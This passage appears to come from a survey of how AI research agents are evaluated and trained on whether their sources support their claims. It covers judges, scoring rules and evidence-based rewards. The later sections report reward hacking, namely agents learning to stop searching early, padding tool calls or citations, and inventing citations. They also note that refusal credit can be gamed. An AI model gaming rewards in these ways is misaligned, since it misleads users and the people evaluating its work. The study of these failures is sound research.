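Suppose a report recommends a supplier because it is certified and has low shipping costs. The check on the certificate gives V = 0.2, and the check on the shipping cost gives V = 0.9. The judge approves both reasoning questions. The first, with a weight of 10, is whether the report justifies its recommendation, and it depends on both facts. The second, with a weight of 5, is whether the report compares shipping costs, and it depends only on the shipping cost. With a threshold of 0.5, the first question gets 0 because the certificate's V is too low, so the reasoning score falls from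 15/15 to 5/15. The average V is 0.55, and the final score is 0.33 × 0.55 = 0.18. Without the gate, it would have been 0.55.

This is closer to how support works in a multi-step argument than a single threshold for the whole response, because a false fact voids only the conclusions that depend on it. However, the false fact lowers the score twice, once through the gate and again through the average. The method also relies on the checklist listing the right dependencies. If the checklist had not linked the recommendation to the certificate, the gate would have had no effect.

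Under this formula, a report could also gain from a false statement. Questions about serious flaws have negative weights, and the gate applies to them too. If a flaw depends on a fact that fails verification, its mark becomes 0 and the penalty disappears, although the lower average V would offset some of the gain.

The systems Lin and colleagues tested in January 2026 scored 42.6% on average, and the best, Gemini Deep Research, scored 57.1%. JADE checks facts against the web rather than the report's own citations, so a true statement with an irrelevant citation could pass its fact check. JADE therefore tests truth more strictly than AVeriTeC does, but it may test less strictly whether the reader can find the support.

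### Accepting only work that passes everything

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, use a rule modelled on a manager's decision to accept or reject a report. The source files for their 70 tasks contain deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Small errors can be expensive, as in one task where miscalculating a single revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis.

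Each response faces about 15 task-specific checks that it either passes or fails. A former management consultant also marks it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, one of which is whether its facts, numbers and citations are accurate. If V is the percentage of checks passed, the rule is:

Accept if no criterion scores 0, the average of the five marks is at least 2.5, and V is at least 80%.

Because five whole-number marks can only average 2.4 or 2.6, the second condition really requires 13 of the 15 points. For comparison, the team also calculates a graded score out of 100:

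Graded score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (average mark / 3) × 100, or 0 if any criterion scores 0.

| Agent | Accepted | Graded score | Responses with a 0 on any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 15.7% | 61.4 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 12.9% | 52.6 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 12.9% | 38.5 | 41.4% |

The acceptance rates correspond to 11, 9 and 9 tasks out of 70, a difference too small to separate the agents. The graded scores do separate them clearly, and the gap of 22.9 points between o3 and Claude is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude lost the most through zeros, including 22 for the accuracy of its facts and sources.

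The two scores serve different purposes. Someone deciding whether to send an agent's report straight to a client needs the acceptance rate, which was low for all three. A developer comparing two versions of an agent would learn little from it, since most improvements would happen below the threshold. The threshold can also reverse the order of individual responses. A report with full marks from the consultant that passes 79% of the checks fails with a graded score of 89.5, while one that averages 2.6 and passes 90% of the checks succeeds with a graded score of 88.3.

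### Finding evidence, using it, and knowing when to stop

None of these rules does much to reward a system for reporting that it found too little evidence. AVeriTeC's label for missing evidence applies when the annotators could not settle the claim, not when the system's own search failed. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called WebDetective that gives credit for a justified refusal to answer.

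Its 200 questions use an altered copy of Wikipedia, in which each fact along the way is visible on only one page. One question asks for the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The software has removed the direct link, so the agent has to learn from Kane's page that Chad Cornes is his brother, from Chad's page that Nicole Cornes is Chad's stepmother, and from Nicole's page that her husband is Graham Cornes. The software can record exactly how far an agent gets. (Even this chain supports the answer only by the everyday standard of entailment, because brothers can have different fathers and a stepmother can remarry.)

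If an agent misses a page, the testers ask the model about the missing fact separately, for example by having it complete "Kane Cornes has brother". An agent has sufficient knowledge if it found or already knew every fact in the chain. This lets the testers score two things separately:

- Use of evidence: does the agent answer correctly when it has every fact, and avoid answering when it does not?
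- Good refusal: does the agent decline to answer when a fact is missing, and only then?

Each gets an F1 score, and the two combine as follows:

Generation score = (F1 for refusal + F1 for use) / 2 × (share of questions with sufficient knowledge)

The table shows five of the 25 models that Song and colleagues tested, all from 2025.

| Model | Correct answers | Sufficient knowledge | Good refusal, F1 | Use of evidence, F1 | Generation score |
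|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 9.4 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.9 | 49.6 | 23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 37.6 | 56.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.0% | 16.0% | 23.6 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 54.0 | 19.5 | 20.0 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same number of correct answers, but Grok 4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked a fact, so its generation score is 50% higher. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had every fact for only 16%, so it must have given at least a third of its correct answers without the full chain of facts.

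GPT-5 had the facts it needed for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so a better search tool would have left many of its errors in place. Song and colleagues found that irrelevant pages contributed to these errors. In about a third of the cases where GPT-5 had every fact, it failed after its own search, which included irrelevant pages, but could answer from the relevant evidence alone.

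With credit for refusal, Doubao 1.6 Flash got almost the same generation score as o3-Pro despite answering barely a quarter as many questions. That may be right for medical advice, but wrong for a search assistant whose users can check a guess. Multiplying by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge only partly stops agents from gaining by refusing everything. An agent that had every fact for 60% of the questions and then refused every question would have a refusal F1 of 57 and a generation score of about 17. OpenAI's o4-Mini scored 12.7, even though it answered 21% of the questions correctly.

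### Credit lost to formatting

All these rules also depend on software to find the answer and the evidence in a system's output before anyone judges them. If the software fails, a well-supported answer scores zero, as an invented one would.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested whether a wrong suggestion earlier in a conversation makes a model miss the right answer when it has the evidence. In a trial with made-up material and a small model, the suggestion appeared to have a very large effect. The model gave 154 correct responses out of 400 without it and none out of 400 with it.

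Pagadala and colleagues read the responses and found that every one marked wrong contained the right answer. The prompt had told the model to name its source, and in those cases it had put a short citation marker directly after the answer. The software treated the marker as part of the answer and found no match. After they deleted the markers and reran the software, it marked all 800 responses correct.

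The model had lost credit for supplying the evidence it was asked for. It added the marker more often after a wrong suggestion, so the fault produced a 38.5-point difference between the two conditions, the kind of effect the experiment was designed to detect. Random formatting errors would have lowered both scores by a similar amount.

The study's other experiments had smaller faults of the same kind. The scoring software rejected answer lines in bold type. It also rejected "115 students" when the list of accepted answers had only "115". In one set of 36 responses, six of the 12 marked wrong gave the right number with a unit or description. Accepting them would have raised the score from 24 to 30.

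Stricter evidence rules create more opportunities for such errors because they require more structure. Several open models in *SIN-Bench* received invalid scores because they could not produce an evidence chain in the required format, which is a different skill from finding evidence. Invalid scores may explain why the reported total for Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.357 when its four component scores average 0.391.

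The evidence that organisers supply can also be faulty. In the first AVeriTeC contest, the Papelo team found that at least one gold document had not come through correctly in 297 of the 500 development examples. In the image contest, the winning team noticed that some saved pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices. It collected the pages again with better software and got 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the images. Part of its lead may therefore have come from collecting the pages again.

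Pagadala and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the responses that the software marks as failures, and suggest counting refusals and missing answers separately from wrong ones. In one of their experiments, the agent Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start in 51 runs, but in 19 of them it searched until it reached its limit and returned nothing. A single accuracy score would not have distinguished those runs, which call for a better stopping rule, from the ones in which it misread the evidence, which call for a better reader.

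## 2024 to 2026: can people or models tell whether a source supports a claim?

Once software has found the answer and the evidence in a system's output, a judge has to decide whether the evidence supports the answer. Citation recall, citation precision and every rule that withholds credit depend on that decision. A program can check a Lean proof by applying exact rules, but a judge has to interpret ordinary prose, and both people and models make many mistakes in doing so.

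### Cases that are hard to judge

An irrelevant page is easy to reject. The difficult sources are on topic and share most of the claim's words.

| Difficulty | Claim | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support | "The Korlund Bridge opened in 1931 and was Norway's longest bridge." | One text gives the year but no length |
| A changed detail | "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms." | A calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum |
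| Unstated background | "Ilse Tarn studied in Norway." | One text places her studies in Bergen |
| Support spread over sources | "The bridge's designer was 29 when it opened." | One text names Tarn and gives the year 1931, and another gives her birth year as 1902 |
| Conflicting sources | "This product has GREENGUARD Gold certification." | The seller claims it, and independent sources contradict it |

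The Korlund examples are invented. The Taylor series claim comes from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which planted it and many other errors in a report to test judges. The certification claim comes from a test of product descriptions in *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

When a source supports only part of a claim, the verdict depends on the scoring rule. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) rejects a whole sentence if any part of it lacks support, even if the rest is right. Model judges don't always follow the scoring rule they are given. Leung and colleagues asked six models for yes-or-no verdicts, but in 29% of the decisions on which the models disagreed, at least one model gave a score of 0.5.

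Checks based on word matching miss changed details. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured this on SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had compared with research papers. Passages that refuted a claim had almost the same vocabulary overlap with it as passages that supported it (0.055 and 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1). Huang and colleagues found that research agents also change findings by extending them to other fields, dropping qualifiers, and swapping cause and effect.

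Judges who apply different standards can disagree about claims that depend on unstated background. The everyday standard of entailment lets a reader supply the fact that Bergen is in Norway. But *SIN-Bench* forbids its model auditors to use outside knowledge, and an auditor that took this literally would reject the claim about Tarn. Xia and colleagues likewise count a claim as unsupported if nothing in the supplied records backs it, even if it is true. In one experiment, they added records that backed the claims without changing the product descriptions, and claims that had been counted as unsupported became supported.

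The age claim shows how support from several sources can look complete when it isn't. Subtracting 1902 from 1931 gives 29, but Tarn would have been 28 if the bridge opened before her birthday that year. A judge who checks the subtraction but doesn't notice that the exact dates are missing will accept the claim. Support can also appear far into a long source. Goo and colleagues warn that showing the judge only the beginning of each passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

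A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show when sources conflict. Xia and colleagues use separate labels for claims that only the seller makes and claims that an independent source confirms. Huang and colleagues have judges check claims against the wider scientific literature, because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Like JADE's fact checks, this method tests the claim itself rather than whether the cited source supports it.

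### How often people agree, and how often they are right

Two annotators in the *GroundedGEO* study independently labelled 370 product claims and agreed on 329 of them, or 89%. They would have agreed on some of these by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance, given how often each label occurred, so κ is (0.89 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.83. That is high, but the annotators were comparing short claims with a fixed set of records.

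Agreement also doesn't show that people are right, because two annotators can make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the sentences they gave to experts. Each expert had PhD-level training and had published research on the subject of the reports they checked. Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained a planted error and 23 were true. The experts judged 87 correctly, or 60.8%. At least 33 of their 56 mistakes were on claims with a planted error, since only 23 claims were true.

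The team then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where the agent disagreed with the expert's label, it submitted its own verdict with evidence, and the expert compared the two arguments and kept the better one. The first of these audits had these results.

| Expert's first verdict | AI's verdict | Hidden claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
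| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Experts accepted most of the AI's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. They finished with 115 correct verdicts (80.4%), compared with 104 for the AI alone. The procedure's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that disagreement triggers the audit, so a mistake the expert and the AI share usually goes unexamined.

Two more audits with stronger agents raised the experts' accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from the experts becoming more familiar with the reports as they reviewed the same claims again. The figures also depend on the mix of claims. Most of the hidden claims were false, so a person who called every claim unsupported would have been right about 84% of the time if the only options were supported and unsupported.

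On the test claims, the first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits together took the other 34.5%, because the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 361, 247 and finally 182. The whole dataset of 944 claims still took more than 400 hours of expert work.

### What model judges accept and reject

Goo and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test on which even strong models had difficulty judging whether a source supports a claim. Newer tests show more precisely where models fail.

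In the verification task of *SIN-Bench*, a model receives a scientific paper, a question, an answer and an evidence chain, and decides whether the chain is enough to support the answer. One experiment compared 24 clearly irrelevant chains with 24 near misses, in which the answer was right but the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete. GPT-5 rejected all the irrelevant chains but only five of the near misses. Gemini 3 Pro rejected six near misses, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected ten. With so few examples, the difference between five and ten could easily be due to chance.

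These scores are far below the 0.5 or so that tossing a coin would have given, although *SIN-Bench* describes them as near chance. The models scored so low because they accepted most of the chains they were shown. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because the near misses were chains that a jury of three models had failed to approve, and if the jury was too strict about a chain, a model that accepted it was marked wrong for a correct verdict. The jurors were drawn from a pool that included GPT-5.

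*GroundedGEO* found the same tendency using human labels. It required automatic judges to reach a κ of at least 0.60 and an average F1 of at least 0.75 across its labels. All three judges failed, and the highest κ was 0.442. The results were better when it measured only whether the judges caught unsupported claims. Qwen3.8-27B caught 82% of them, and 94% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. DeepSeek-Flash caught only 27%, accepted 55% as supported and gave no verdict on the rest.

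Inconsistent human labels don't explain these failures. The benchmark's makers labeled each claim when they wrote it, and their labels agreed closely with the annotators' (κ = 0.859). The notable exception was five basic statements about products, which the annotators marked as unsupported and the makers had labeled as claims that only the seller makes. Xia and colleagues left open whether this was a mistake or a difference in standards.

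The judges tested by Leung and colleagues at the consultancy PwC mostly made the opposite error, rejecting citations that supported their claims. The team built a report covering 25 topics and edited about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date or reversing a cause. Eight models then judged 624 pairs of claims and citations. They rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest edits and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the supporting citations.

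The two patterns may reflect different kinds of bad evidence. When a claim has been edited, the source usually contains a detail that contradicts it, such as "infinite" where the claim has "finite". In a near miss, nothing on the page contradicts the claim, so the judge has to notice that something is missing. The instructions also matter. Leung's team told its judges to reject any fact that was missing from the source or that they could not verify, which would push them towards rejecting too much.

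The more expensive judges were not clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the eight, cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. Their F1 scores for factual support were 0.750 and 0.649, the highest and lowest in the group, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115, had support, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the judges. The labels also came from a council of six models, with a person reviewing every decision, and two of the eight judges were part of that council.

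An F1 score also doesn't show whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects more often. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar scores, 0.671 and 0.649, but their published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 26% of the pairs and GPT-OSS-120B about 12%. The same report would therefore look more than twice as well supported if GPT-5.4-mini judged it.

### Finding a fault in a long piece of work

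Judges have more trouble when they must find the fault themselves. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took real runs by research agents and introduced one fault into each, in the reasoning, tool use or final report. The judge scored the original and altered versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning faults, 54.5% of the tool faults and 47.5% of the report faults, so they missed many faults that human annotators had confirmed. This doesn't mean they did worse than guessing, because equal scores counted as failures and a judge that overlooked the fault would often give both versions the same score.

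Judging one step or section at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on reports from 32.5% to 56.9%. A small fault has less effect on a judge's score when thousands of sound words surround it. But some faults, such as drifting away from the question, were easier to see in the whole text. A grader who doesn't know where the fault is would also have to check every section, and the comparison leaves out the false alarms this would produce.

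### Judges that flag different citations

Goo and colleagues ran five automatic judges on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. Two studies that use different judges could therefore report a sixfold difference in unsupported citations even if their systems perform equally well.

The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. The team compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, measuring agreement separately for each verdict:

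Agreement on flags = 2 × (citations both judges flag) / (flags by the first judge + flags by the second)

Suppose two judges each flag 20 of the 300 citations, with six in common. They give the same verdict on 272 of the 300 citations, or 91%, but only 12 of their 40 flags, or 0.30, are on citations that both flagged. The real results were similar, with agreement of 0.27 to 0.30 on which citations to flag and 0.90 to 0.96 on which to accept. Correcting every citation that one judge flagged would leave most of the citations flagged by another judge uncorrected.

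One possible remedy is to let several judges vote. Leung and colleagues suggest that combining judges could reduce noise, while Goo and colleagues object that a vote still has no connection to the truth. How much voting helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each accept 30% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 22%. If they all accept the same unsupported claims, the vote still accepts 30%. An evaluator needs human labels to find out which case applies, and can also use those labels to correct a single judge.

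### Correcting a measured support rate

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If 60 of every 100 claims are supported, it accepts 57 of those and 12 of the other 40. It therefore reports a support rate of 69% when the true rate is 60%.

In general, let p be the true support rate and m the rate that the judge reports. Let a be the share of supported claims it accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims it accepts. Then:

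m = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Multiplying out gives m = b + (a − b) × p, which rearranges to:

p = (m − b) / (a − b)

In the example, p = (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60. The formula requires a to be larger than b. If they were equal, the judge would accept supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its verdicts could not be used to estimate the true rate.

The DeepFact study shows how large the distortion can be in practice. The published accuracy, precision and recall of its automatic checkers imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported. They also imply that three of the checkers, all using GPT-4.1, would have reported the following percentages of claims as supported.

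| Checker | Supported claims accepted (a) | Unsupported claims accepted (b) | Support rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 78% | 91% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | 23% | 63% |

SAFE judges claims from short search extracts and often rejects them when it finds no match. GPT-Researcher tends to accept a source just because it is on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details. Its reported rate is close to the truth partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and it was still wrong about 17% of the claims. The comparison may also favour DeepFact-Eval because it had proposed some of the corrections that the experts accepted into the final labels.

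The correction works only if a and b are measured on the same kind of claims and evidence as the rate being corrected. On *SIN-Bench*, GPT-5 accepted none of the irrelevant chains and 79% of the near misses, so b could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79 depending on the kind of bad evidence. If 60% of claims were supported and GPT-5 accepted 95% of those, it would accept 57% of all claims when the bad evidence was all irrelevant and 89% when it was all near misses.

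Borrowed error rates can even give impossible results. On SciFact, the strictest judge that Goo and colleagues tested accepted 25% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones. On the research agents' answers, the same judge accepted at least 82% of citations. With these figures, the formula gives a support rate of (0.82 − 0.03) / (0.25 − 0.03), or about 359%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the strict judge's high count of unsupported citations to its tendency to reject good ones, and they cite the 25% as evidence. The judge may have this tendency, but the 25% acceptance rate cannot apply to these answers, because the judge would then have accepted far fewer citations.

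The same team found this problem when it tried to guarantee that a judge would catch 90% of unsupported citations. Their judge gives each citation a score for how likely it is to be supported, and flags everything at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, they put the scores of n known unsupported citations in order from lowest to highest and take the one at position k:

k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

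With 99 known unsupported citations, the threshold is the 90th score. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so the judge has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This worked on new examples like those used to set the threshold, which paired claims with other passages from the same paper. On the harder unsupported claims in SciFact, the judge caught only 37% at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people must then review more flagged citations.

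If 3 to 18% of an agent's citations are unsupported, a random sample of 200 labeled citations will contain only about 6 to 36 unsupported ones, too few to estimate b well. Even with 100 unsupported examples, a measured b of 0.30 has a margin of error of about nine points. In the earlier example, this uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate anywhere from about 54 to 65%.

Comparing two systems is easier if the judge has the same error rates on both. The reported difference is then (a − b) times the true one, so a gap of 10 points would appear as 6.5 but the ranking would be correct. If one system produces near misses and the other cites irrelevant pages, however, b will differ between them, and the worse system could appear better.

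A correction of this kind can show that about 60 claims in 100 are supported, but not which ones, so it cannot fix individual verdicts. An evaluator who withholds credit from individual answers therefore needs a better judge or a person to review the doubtful cases.

### When each statement has support but the answer does not follow

A judge could assess every statement in an answer correctly and still overlook a missing step between them. REVEAL, a 2024 dataset, helps researchers test programs that check reasoning steps. It labels the individual steps in an answer, but not the steps that the writer left out.

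Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, look for missing steps with a method called LogicScore. One of their examples asks who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The answer is Warner Music Group, and the explanation, slightly simplified, has four statements:

- Steve Stevens played guitar on the *Top Gun* theme.
- Steve Stevens released an album called *Atomic Playboys*.
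- Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, California.
- Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group.

Each statement has a citation, and the final answer is right. But nothing in the explanation connects Stevens with Warner Bros. Records, so a reader cannot tell why that label is relevant.

LogicScore has a model split an explanation into single statements and identify the two people, places or things that each one connects. The search starts from the correct answer and moves backwards through statements that share a name, until it reaches something mentioned in the question. It produces two scores:

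Completeness = 1 if there is a path from the question to the answer, and 0 otherwise.

Essentiality = (statements on the path) / (all statements), or 0 if there is no path.

In the example, the search moves from Warner Music Group to Warner Bros. Records and can go no further, so both scores are 0. If the explanation also stated that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records, Completeness would be 1. Essentiality would be 3/5 because the album and the Burbank address are not on the path.

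Yan and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro had an attribution precision of 92.85%, a measure of how well its citations supported its statements, but an Essentiality of 35.11%. Their full results give the model higher Essentiality scores, from 39% to 54%, on three sets of multi-step questions. An answer without a path gets an Essentiality of 0, so dividing Essentiality by Completeness gives the average share of statements on the path among answers that have one.

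| Gemini 3 Pro | Path found | Essentiality | Statements on the path, when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 78.7% | 39.7% | 50% |
| MuSiQue | 59.2% | 39.0% | 66% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.8% | 53.9% | 63% |

The similar Essentiality scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue have different causes. On MuSiQue, the method found no path for about 41% of the explanations. On HotpotQA, it usually found a path, but half the statements in those explanations were not on that path.

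Essentiality therefore measures both gaps in the explanation and conciseness. True and useful background also lowers the score, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that 65% of the reasoning was wrong. Completeness is more relevant to whether the answer has support, but it is also seriously limited because a path requires only shared names, not entailment. The statements "Ilse Tarn designed the Korlund Bridge" and "Ilse Tarn once gave a lecture in Norway" form a path from the bridge to Norway, but they don't establish where she studied.

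Within these limits, the method finds paths fairly reliably. On 100 sampled answers, its Completeness verdicts matched people's verdicts more closely than did those of a model that judged the whole explanation at once. Overlap with the human verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 on MuSiQue and 0.98 on 2WikiMultiHopQA for LogicScore, against 0.84 and 0.82 for the model. The team tested the method only on questions whose reasoning forms a chain. A search for a single chain of names would not suit a question that needs a comparison, such as which of two writers was born first.

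A third score suggests why a judge who reads the whole explanation can miss a gap. The team gave a second model the question and the explanation, without the sources, and checked whether it reached the same short answer. It did so for 94% of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations on MuSiQue, although only 59% of the explanations had a complete path. The second model may have filled in the missing steps from memory, or picked out an answer that the explanation already stated. A judge who knows that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records could also fill in that step from memory and not notice that the explanation leaves it out.

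## 2025 to 2026: what happens when systems are trained on evidence scores

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A fault in the score does more damage in training than in a test, because the model can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking.

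Most developers of search agents have rewarded only correct final answers, which are easy to check. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *Chaining the Evidence* that their agent, trained this way, made fewer searches as training continued. It tended to find an answer that fitted the last part of a question without checking the other conditions, and it got full reward whenever that answer was right. Rewards for evidence are meant to prevent this, much as step-level rewards do in mathematics.

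### A bonus for a connected chain

Zhang and colleagues calculate an evidence score in four steps:

1. Before training, a model splits each question into single-fact requirements, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. The Korlund question becomes "X designed the Korlund Bridge" and "X studied engineering in Y", where Y is the answer.
2. A judge checks whether the agent's response names everything in a requirement.
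3. The judge checks whether the cited pages support the requirement with those names filled in.
4. A program starts from the answer and moves between supported requirements that share a name. Any requirement it cannot reach does not count.

Evidence score = (requirements that pass every check) / (all requirements)

Suppose an agent answers "Norway" and names Ilse Tarn, but cites only Text 1, which says that she designed the bridge. Text 1 supports the first requirement but not the second, which is the only link between Tarn and Norway, so the program cannot reach the first either. The agent scores 0/2, but would score 1/2 without step 4.

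The reward combines this score with the outcome:

Reward = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × (E / E_max)

O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, E is the evidence score, and E_max is the highest evidence score among the attempts at the same question. A wrong answer gets 0, however good its evidence. A correct answer with no support still gets 0.7, so evidence can raise the reward for a correct answer but isn't required to earn one.

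Training can still discourage unsupported answers, because it compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If an attempt scores 0.7 and three others score 1, the average of the four is 0.925, and the 0.7 attempt becomes less likely in future. If the other three are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.175, and the same attempt becomes more likely.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger of the two models that the team trained, on four tests of difficult searching.

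| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for answers only | Rewarded for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

When agents could read and write twice as much text as in training, those trained with the evidence reward scored an average of 6.0 points higher than those trained with the answer-only reward. Under the training limit, the lead was 2.6 points, and the answer-only agent also beat the original model. With the doubled limit it no longer did, which fits the finding that it had learned to stop early.

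The evidence improved less. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, which had about ten requirements each, the evidence-trained agent gave connected support for an average of 5.2 requirements. The average was 4.5 before reinforcement learning and 4.0 after answer-only training.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with altered versions of the reward. These are its average scores on the same four tests:

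| Reward | Average correct, % |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Answers only | 28.7 |
| Answers and evidence | 36.6 |
| The same, without the connection check | 31.9 |
| The same, with the evidence bonus for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The last version did worst because a wrong answer with some evidence can score above average when few attempts are correct, and training then encourages such answers. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small reward for correct formatting. When the agent got this reward regardless of its answer, formatting improved steadily but accuracy did not. Giving the reward only for correct answers solved the problem.

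### Credit for what each search adds

A single reward for a whole attempt encourages its useless searches along with its useful ones. *Dr.Credit*, from September 2026, also scores each search and page visit. It is designed for research reports, which have no single correct answer, so it starts from a list of requirements for the report. For each requirement, a judge records the support found so far and gives a newly opened page 0.5 for valuable new evidence, 0.2 for partial new support and 0 for nothing new.

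If the Korlund question were such a task, the scores might be:

| Page opened | Who designed the bridge | Where the designer studied | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Another article naming Tarn as the designer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the record, the second page would also earn 0.5, and the agent could keep earning credit for the same fact. A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each requirement supported by a snippet from a result the agent never opened. Credit for any one step cannot exceed 1.

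On four tests of research reports, the trained agent averaged 61.7 out of 100, compared with 58.2 for an otherwise identical agent rewarded only for its final report. Scoring pages without the record lowered the average on three of the tests by 3.0 points. Training took 15% less time, despite about 29 extra judgments per attempt, partly because the agent learned to finish in fewer steps.

The agent found evidence sooner, but not more of it overall. By a measure based on the same credits, it led for the first ten steps, but the comparison agent was slightly ahead after twelve. The four tests grade the content and quality of reports, not their citations, so the gains do not show that the citations improved. In training, only 9% of the reward for the final report depends on whether sources support the claims citing them.

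### More citations without more support

An agent can raise some evidence scores without improving its evidence. Suppose a report makes ten claims. One agent cites its best page for each claim, and seven of the pages support their claims. Another agent cites five pages for each. Nine claims have at least one supporting page, but only 12 of the 50 citations support their claims.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
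|---|---|---|---|
| One page per claim | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Five pages per claim | 9/10 = 0.90 | 12/50 = 0.24 | 0.38 |

A reward based on recall alone favours the second agent. Adding precision favours the first agent, but only if precision measures support. If precision instead measured whether pages were on topic, and all ten of the first agent's pages and 45 of the second's were on topic, the second agent would again score higher, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.82.

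Two published rewards use this weaker kind of precision. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025) checks whether the snippets cited for a claim are collectively relevant to it. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a snippet passes if it supports some key points of the statement. Dr.Credit is stricter because its score for each claim combines joint support with the share of sources that support it individually.

Researchers have observed this kind of padding in training, though with rewards for things other than citations. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward for making every necessary tool call and no penalty for extra ones. The agent made 98% of the necessary calls but averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of runs it reached its limit without answering. When the reward included precision, the agent made about three calls and always finished. In *Reward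 Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for matching human criticisms learned to write far too many criticisms, and its test results got worse.

For citations, the evidence is less direct. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per response, as a precaution against agents raising their scores by mass citation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared base models with versions that developers had trained further, for example to follow instructions. The further training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It ranked the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

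A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore have favoured these models. Naboulsi does not conclude that such a reward caused the inventions, because the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. To find out, researchers would have to change the reward during training.

### Easier claims and words that suit the judge

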